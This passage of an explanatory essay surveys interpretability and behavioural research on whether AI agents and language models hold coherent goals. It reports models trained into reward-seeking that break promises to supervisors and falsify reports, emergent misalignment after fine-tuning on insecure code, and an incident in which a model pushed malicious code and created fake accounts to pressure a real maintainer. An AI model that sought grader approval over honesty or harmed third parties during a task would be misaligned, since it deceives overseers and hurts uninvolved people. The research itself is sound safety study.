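### The location of the cheese

In 2023, Mini and colleagues tried this on the maze network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at how the channels changed when the cheese moved and picked out 11 that seemed to track its position.

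They first replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the position of the cheese, though other features of the maze have some influence.

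A second check gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the same replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Replacing the cheese channels had a larger effect, and only their effect was greater when the cheese could be anywhere, but much of it remained when the cheese was in the same place.

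The researchers then set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, at the point in one channel that corresponded to a chosen place in the maze. The network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, tried every open square as a target and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path. This is a kind of average probability per move. In 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a ten-step path, a value of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of making all ten moves without a single pause or wrong turn, and 0.695 means a 2.6% chance. An agent can still arrive after a few wasted moves, so these figures understate how often the edit succeeds.

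The edits gave only partial control over where the network went. They worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner, where the network tended to go anyway, though they made it more likely to reach even distant squares. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

It is also unclear how far the edit changed the goal. Moving the activation was much like moving the cheese, so it changed where the network went to get cheese without making it seek anything else. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. This made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese,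 though we would expect it to if the difference controlled how much the network wanted cheese.

They did something similar for the corner by comparing each maze with a version whose path reached further into the top right. Adding that difference made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it had no clear effect. Adding the corner difference while subtracting the cheese difference produced both effects. At least two partly separate influences therefore seem to affect where the network goes, which fits a description with several goals better than one with a single goal stored in one place.

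### Plans inside Sokoban networks

A goal description also implies that the agent takes the actions needed to reach the outcome. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

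The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would next leave the square, and in which direction. Both predicted far better from the network's activations than from the same square of the visible board. Across the whole grid, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

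These routes changed as the network computed. In some levels, the network began with a short route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes became better predictions of the player's later moves. During training, the ability to solve more levels with extra time emerged together with routes that the probes could read.

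To test whether the routes affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels that could be solved by a short way or a long way. The network normally chose the short one. They edited its activations to mark the short way as "never" and to point the first step along the long way. In some levels the edits targeted the player's path, and in others a box's route. They used 25 levels of each type, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions. An edit counted as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long way. For comparison, they also made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

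| Layer edited | Player's path: trained probe | Player's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits with random probes often sent the player the long way too, and their success varied widely from one probe to another, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The trained probes' lead is therefore not very convincing for box routes in the first layer, but in the third layer it is large for both kinds of edit.

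These edits changed the plan but not the goal. The player took a worse route but still got every box onto a target, as we would expect if the network has a plan that serves a further goal. An experiment closer to moving the cheese would make the network treat an ordinary square as a target and test whether it then planned to push boxes there.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how such a network plans. Certain channels store future moves. Each has its own direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will go in that direction. Small sets of weights, applied identically across the grid, extend the planned routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that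 another route can form.

Fodor and Dennett could each find support in this. The plan is an explicit structure that represents future moves and causes them, as Fodor would want. But it emerges from many small operations on neighbouring squares, none of which represents solving the level, which is the kind of process Dennett had in mind. In the review, Dennett asked how Fodor would classify someone who believed in inner states that have content and cause behaviour but are too unlike beliefs and desires to vindicate common sense. The Sokoban plan is a good candidate for such a state, because it can be wrong about where a box will go and editing it changes what the player does, but it isn't quite a belief or a desire.

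### Personas and sub-goals in language models

Language models do many more kinds of things than maze agents, so one internal state that shifted all these behaviors together would be more striking. Researchers have looked for such a state behind emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then steered the original model by increasing the activity of one feature at a time. Feature 10, which they named the "toxic persona", pushed the model most strongly towards misalignment. In the text the model had originally learned from, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among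 prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, it was most active on those that tried to give the assistant a different character.

They concluded that the feature represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. That would explain why misbehaviour spreads from one topic to another. If the narrow training makes this character more active, the model will answer as the character would on every topic, including those the training never covered. If the model had only learned separate responses, there would be no such reason to expect bad answers about code, say, to go with bad answers about medicine.

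*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the method to three smaller open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers raised a feature in a well-behaved model to test whether it is enough to cause misalignment, and lowered it in a misaligned model to test whether the misalignment depends on it. They chose the steering strength that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%, since steering strongly enough in almost any direction makes a model incoherent.

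A persona is a shared cause, but it needn't be a goal. A villainous character may give cruel advice in one conversation and boast in the next without trying to achieve anything. To support a goal description of the feature, researchers would have to find that the steered model acts differently in different circumstances because each action leads to the same outcome. If it only answers in character everywhere, "it is playing a villain" summarizes its behavior better than any statement of what it wants.

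*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing for goals. It studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers identified 250 "goal heads", copied some of their internal states from one run of the model into another, and let the model continue writing. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged whether the continuation pursued the sub-goal the edit should have produced, the one the model would have pursued without it, a mixture of the two, or neither. Only the first outcome counts as a success, so an edit that merely confuses the model does not.

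The researchers also checked whether their method of reading the current sub-goal from the activations gave the new sub-goal after the edit. If it did but the behaviour didn't change, they would have found a record of the sub-goal that the model doesn't use. Even a complete success would fall short of the simplest form of Fodor's picture, because the edit involves hundreds of heads, and because a sub-goal is one step in a task and may depend on other goals that the edit doesn't change.

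### What success and failure would show

When an edit of this kind succeeds, the goal description summarizes past behaviour and also lets us correctly predict what happens when we change one part of the system. A list of separate triggers gives us no reason to expect that result. But a successful edit doesn't refute Dennett, who never denied that some systems might have a single internal state behind a goal. It also doesn't show that every goal needs one, since that is a claim about what should count as a goal.

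An edit that doesn't change behavior is harder to interpret, because a network may store the same information in several places. Editing one channel of the maze network left ten other known cheese channels untouched, along with anything else that tracked the cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that editing one layer at a time never changed a language model's move in 456 runs. The goal may be absent, or it may be spread over several layers. The evidence against a shared state is stronger if researchers edit many places at once and still see only isolated changes.

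Suppose researchers found that an agent's responses all had separate causes. "It wants to reach the corner" could still predict nearly everything the agent did in familiar mazes, because training had strengthened each response for helping it get there. We would have less reason to trust the prediction in unfamiliar mazes. Suppose reaching the corner in a new kind of maze takes ten different responses, each with a 90% chance of still working. If they succeed or fail independently, all ten will work only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. If they all depend on one state and fail only when it fails, all ten will work 90% of the time. Each response works 90% of the time in both cases, so checking responses one at a time would not reveal the difference.

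A shared state also affects how an agent goes wrong. If its responses have separate causes, a faulty agent will probably do most things properly and then get stuck. If one shared state is set to the wrong place, every response can work and the agent will go there efficiently, as the maze network often did when researchers changed a single activation.

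## How coherently trained AI systems behave across contexts

For most large models, nobody knows whether a single internal state lies behind what looks like a goal. Researchers can still check for coherent generalization, which means that the same goal predicts what a system does in varied new contexts. Consistent behaviour alone is not enough, since a single habit, such as being polite, can show up in every conversation a chatbot has.

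The rival prediction, based on similarity, is that a system will treat a new case like the training cases it most resembles. This is hard to apply to a large language model, which has learned from so much text that almost any new case resembles some of it. It is easier to apply to a short final stage of training on examples of a known kind, because we can then say fairly clearly which new cases resemble those examples.

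### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the conversation presented the insecure code as educational.

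Similarity to the fine-tuning examples predicted the new cases poorly, because it implied bad code and little change elsewhere. It also doesn't explain why the effects of training on the educational examples, which contained insecure code too, did not spread to other contexts. The difference was whether the assistant was doing something harmful to the person it was supposed to help. "It has become willing to harm people" therefore predicts the results better than any list of triggers that mention code.

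This willingness needn't be a goal. A model that wanted to harm people would often be pleasant and give subtly bad advice, since openly toxic answers make readers suspicious. Toxic answers fit better with a model playing an unpleasant character, as the persona features suggested.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, which is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. The model would then lose a restraint without necessarily gaining a goal or a character. This would also affect its behavior on unrelated subjects, but the explanation has to account for why training on insecure code presented as educational left the restraint in place.

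The effects of training on good behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. Compared with a baseline that used the same amount of computing power, the training improved results on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks. If 50 benchmark scores were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, 40 or more would rise only about once in 84,000 tries. Benchmarks overlap, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

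This result is weaker evidence about goals than the insecure-code result. The training situations covered health, science, education and other domains, so many of the benchmarks probably resembled some of them. That similarity could account for much of the improvement.

### Changing a belief while the task stays the same

If we could change only a system's beliefs about how to achieve its goal, a description of that goal would predict a particular change in behaviour. A list of triggers in the task would predict no change, since the triggers would still be there.

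*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The paper calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what the developers want. Similarly, in an ordinary CoinRun level, an agent that seeks the coin behaves just like one that heads for the right-hand end.

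The simplest way to tell whether a model is trying to satisfy the user or the grader would be to write in the prompt that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. In one such case, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training answered "4". But a capable model may recognize a planted cue as a test. One model sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so its apparent loyalty to users was an attempt to please a grader.

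Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one experiment, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer the longer for-loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then received the same programming tasks. The measure is

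gap = rate₁ − rate₂

where rate₁ is how often the first copy used comprehensions and rate₂ is how often the second did. A positive gap means that the model tended to side with the grader.

The documents had to describe two parties in conflict. If they had mentioned only the grader, a model that cared about users might have used comprehensions because it inferred that users liked them too. Early experiments with only one party had this problem. When the documents state that users want the opposite, a desire to serve users can't explain a shift towards comprehensions.

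The documents also described only what each party rewards, never how AI models behave. This precaution matters because training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can change that behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. They found that documents discussing the AI model Claude's tendency to do this, without showing any examples, could make a model do it more often or less often.

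To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please graders, the gap against users on comprehensions was 81 percentage points. The version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and a bias towards graders in the original model. The test itself could also favour the grader on some tasks, but a constant bias of that sort would not produce a trend over the course of training.

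The researchers looked for such a trend in four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. All four came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. The experiment covered three matters of coding style and four parties, the fourth being a fictional European law. Four parties make six pairs, and each pair can disagree in two directions, so the researchers fine-tuned 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 copies of each checkpoint. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

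Averaged over all 14, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, we would expect those gaps to grow too. The trend toward the grader was clear on the short Python tasks but mixed on two other sets, one of them a collection of ordinary programming exercises.

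### Promises and graders

Coding style has no moral weight, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test on honesty instead. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

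| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change is easier to compare in odds, because a percentage near 0 can't fall much further and one near 100 can't rise much further. A rate of 87% is odds of about 6.7 to 1, and 9% is about 0.1 to 1. Swapping the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint, compared with about 2 in the early one.

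Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as the copy that scored 87%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore did little to make the model less honest, while the opposite belief made it much more honest. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second task, which pressures the model to falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap in the early checkpoint and a large one in the late checkpoint.

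Here a goal description clearly predicted behavior better than similarity to earlier training did. The two copies had the same history before fine-tuning, read equal amounts about each party, and faced the same tasks. Those tasks resembled their earlier training equally closely, so similarity gives us no reason to expect the copies to differ. The description "It seeks the grader's approval" predicts which copy will use more comprehensions and which will break more promises. The three style preferences also tended to shift together, as we would expect from Sober's reasoning about common causes if they all depended on one state.

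The model's remarks about its graders would have been a poor substitute for this test. On a separate set of evaluations, such remarks appeared in 30% to 32% of transcripts for both checkpoints, even though the effect of changing the belief differed greatly between them.

By Bennett's standard, replacing the goal with a single learned rule, "do whatever the grader rewards", only restates the goal.

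A more serious gap is that the evidence doesn't show which goal the model has. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification and so protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3's reasoning says people commonly reacted to it by concluding that the model only wanted reward on its current task and so was less of a worry. The researcher concludes instead that "we can't tell what it is". The two aims would lead to different behavior if the model believed that the grader no longer had any power over it, but these experiments did not try to create that belief.

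The findings also apply only to the kinds of task tested. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might attend to graders when it writes code but rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat. The description would then have to be "it seeks the grader's approval in contexts like these", which combines a goal with a trigger.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, applied the same test to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. A model can learn to cheat by a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any interest in what graders think. But in gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the training. Choosing between loops and comprehensions has nothing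 to do with cheating, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a set of tricks. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. They note that this agrees with Redwood's impression that Kimi had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

### Abilities that models leave unused

When we attribute a goal to a system, we also expect it to use its abilities to pursue that goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) give a model a goal in the prompt and measure how far it uses its abilities to achieve it. Poor performance alone doesn't show that a model is failing to use its abilities, because it may be using them fully and still lack the skill the task requires.

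Suppose a model can measure a block correctly 95% of the time, and a task requires four correct measurements. If the model used this ability fully, it would succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If it succeeds only 60% of the time, lack of measuring skill doesn't explain the 21-point gap. It may have measured three blocks and guessed the height of the fourth.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require combining several abilities. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, meaning they did not make full use of their abilities. The measure of goal-directedness provided information that performance alone did not, and it generalized across tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable trait. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

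These models acted in the direction of the goal in the prompt, but were less successful than the goal would predict. Similarity could explain the shortfall if the models had practised each ability separately and seldom in combination. A weakly held goal could explain it equally well. Either way, someone who predicts a model's behaviour from a goal should not assume that the model will do everything it can to achieve it.

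### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines a simpler case in more detail. Its agent, the open language model GPT-OSS-20B, reads a text map and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 300 maps, with ten maps for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities. It took more wrong steps on larger maps and on maps with more walls.

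The researchers then rotated the maps, reflected them, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start with the goal, all of which left the difficulty the same. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. An agent that relied on familiar layouts, for example by tending to go down and to the right, should have done worse on some of the altered maps. The description "it heads for the goal square, but plans imperfectly" predicted these results better than similarity to a usual layout would have.

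The next experiment added a key and a locked door that blocked the way. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its few wrong moves, 75% took it towards the key. We might expect about half to do so by chance, because on an open map two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to any given square.

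A third version offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, compared with the 50% we would expect if it had no preference. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs and in 75.5% on the same maps without a key. The researchers conclude that the key lowered its success, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

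The goal of reaching the goal square summarizes the agent's behavior well. It predicts that the agent will ignore a useless key, which it did in 83% of the runs without a door. A trigger such as "approach nearby keys" better describes the other 17%. The model has probably read about many games in which keys are worth having, so we would expect it to approach keys in a game that resembles them. Agents studied by Langosco and colleagues similarly went out of their way to collect surplus keys, although those agents had learned from rewards in a very similar game.

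The researchers also used probes on the network's activations and found a rough picture of where the agent and the goal were. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that picture, so some moves that look like lapses may be sensible given a mistaken belief about the map. Scoring a goal on behaviour alone will therefore give too low a score if it assumes that the agent knows exactly where everything is. After the model had reasoned in writing, the activations contained less about the layout and more about the next move.

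### Systematic and inconsistent errors

If an agent pursues the wrong goal, its errors should have a direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests for this by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a system's error, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the inconsistent part, such as picking different answers on different attempts. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

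For example, suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and measure errors by squared distance. Bias² is then the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
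|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A 60% of the time, otherwise B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A 60% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

The first model behaves as though it wanted to answer B. The second and third are wrong equally often, but the second has a lower error-incoherence because it always makes the same mistake. Pure guessing has a lower error-incoherence than either. A model that gives one particular wrong answer with probability q, and otherwise the right one, has an error-incoherence of 1 − q. This value rises as the model becomes more accurate, even though its mistakes are still all the same. A high value therefore doesn't show that the mistakes have no pattern.

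The paper takes its name from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 idea that a single goal describes systems' behaviour less well as they become more intelligent. In a synthetic environment, variance became the main source of error as models grew larger. The paper argues that AI systems often misbehave because they are a "hot mess", and that such failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

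This kind of coherence means that errors are consistent, whereas goal attribution needs a single goal that predicts behavior across contexts. The CoinRun agent consistently ran past the coin, but a thermostat with a faulty sensor also makes consistent errors. An agent could also make the same mistake every time in one context and an unrelated mistake every time in another. Its variance would be zero in both contexts, yet there might be no single goal that predicts both mistakes.

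Variation in an agent's actions can also hide consistency in its results. If a maze agent chooses at random between two equally short routes, its moves differ from run to run, but it always arrives at the same place. A test for goals should therefore score the outcome as well as the moves.

When the outcome varies between attempts at the same problem, neither similarity nor a goal can predict which error will come next, because the input is the same each time. We can only attach an error rate to whichever description we use, as Dennett did with his noisy bars. If such errors come to make up most failures as models grow, knowing a model's goal will help less in predicting its failures, even if the goal predicts its successes well.

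### Answers that don't match actions

Some inconsistencies are quite regular. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one that came to light there by accident. In July 2026, during a test of cybersecurity skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

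Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the model in simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. More evidence that the maintainer was real changed its answers but not its actions, and it still attacked in every run with the most evidence. When explicitly told not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

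Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this discrepancy depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a discrepancy only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. This may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment, so its good behaviour here is weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

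Someone who had only talked to Mythos 5 might have said that it wants to avoid harming people, which would have predicted its actions poorly. Saying that it wants to finish the task predicts them better, because it implies that new evidence about the maintainer will make no difference. But a model that wanted to finish the task no matter what would also have ignored the instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 obeyed that instruction in 22 of 25 runs.

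Someone who knowingly does harm because they don't care about it can be coherent, since their beliefs stay the same throughout. By contrast, Mythos 5 frequently stated while attacking that its targets were simulated, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. In other runs it didn't consider harm at all. Across the models that attacked, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. To predict Mythos 5 with the intentional stance, we would have to attribute one set of beliefs to it when it answers questions and another when it works on a task.

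Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, which would require detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model. If most of that training consisted of short exchanges, the discrepancy would be expected, because direct questions are much more similar to short exchanges than long technical tasks are. In these cases, a list of the model's learned responses, with separate entries for questions and tasks, predicts its behavior at least as well as any single goal does.

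The o3 result seems to show the opposite, since a change in belief there produced a large change in action. But the o3 checkpoints learned from thousands of documents during fine-tuning, whereas Mythos 5 encountered the evidence while working. Its answers show that it could use that evidence when asked about it. The beliefs also differed in subject, since the o3 checkpoints learned what would earn approval and Mythos 5 learned who would be hurt. A model that cares much more about approval than about harm would respond strongly to information about approval and weakly to information about harm.

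### Why varied training might favour coherence

Training may determine how coherent a system becomes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

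*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how strongly a response shows the trait, w is how much training multiplies that response's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov, is positive when responses that show the trait tend to gain more than others. Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait, and one training step gives them a w of 1.5 and the rest a w of 1. Then w̄ is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.08, so the trait's share rises by 0.08 / 1.1, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%.

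A trait can spread without causing the reward. In a toy experiment, reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, and the researchers set a correlation between quality and an unrelated trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no response showed at the start could not spread.

To see why variety might matter, imagine 2,000 rounds of training split evenly among several environments. Each environment has a local trick that is useless elsewhere, while one general strategy works in all of them. Suppose a strategy doubles in strength for every 100 rounds in which it works, and the general strategy starts out 1,000 times weaker than any local trick.

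| Environments | Doublings of each local trick | Doublings of the general strategy | Final strength of the general strategy compared with a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1/1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | About equal |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 33 times |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 524 times |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. With more environments, each trick gets less practice, while the general strategy gets the same amount. The example favors the general strategy, however, because training would rarely strengthen a strategy that the model rarely tries. The strategy may also be harder to learn. If it needed 200 rounds for each doubling, it would end up only about half as strong as the tricks, even with 20 environments.

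*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, which compares reasoning about reward with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. The less likely a system is to reason about reward at the start, the more diverse its training must be for that reasoning to become dominant. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

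A preference for general strategies favours some general goals over others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares schemers with fitness-seekers, a class of systems that includes reward-seekers. Both have a single goal that applies in every context, so training might reinforce both more often than a narrow habit. But a schemer also has to check that behaving well still serves its long-term goal. If training never requires this check, the check may disappear, leaving a system that simply seeks reward.

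Varied training also can't separate two goals that earn the same reward in every environment. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped because running to the right then earned less, but a model that correctly works out what its grader rewards does no worse when developers add new environments. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that broader training would remove reward-seeking, and if the prediction about variety is right, such training could make reward-seeking more common.

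The trend in o3 fits that prediction but doesn't test it, because later checkpoints had more training but not necessarily more varied training. A proper test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments with the same amount of compute, and measure how strongly each copy responds to a change in what it believes the grader rewards.
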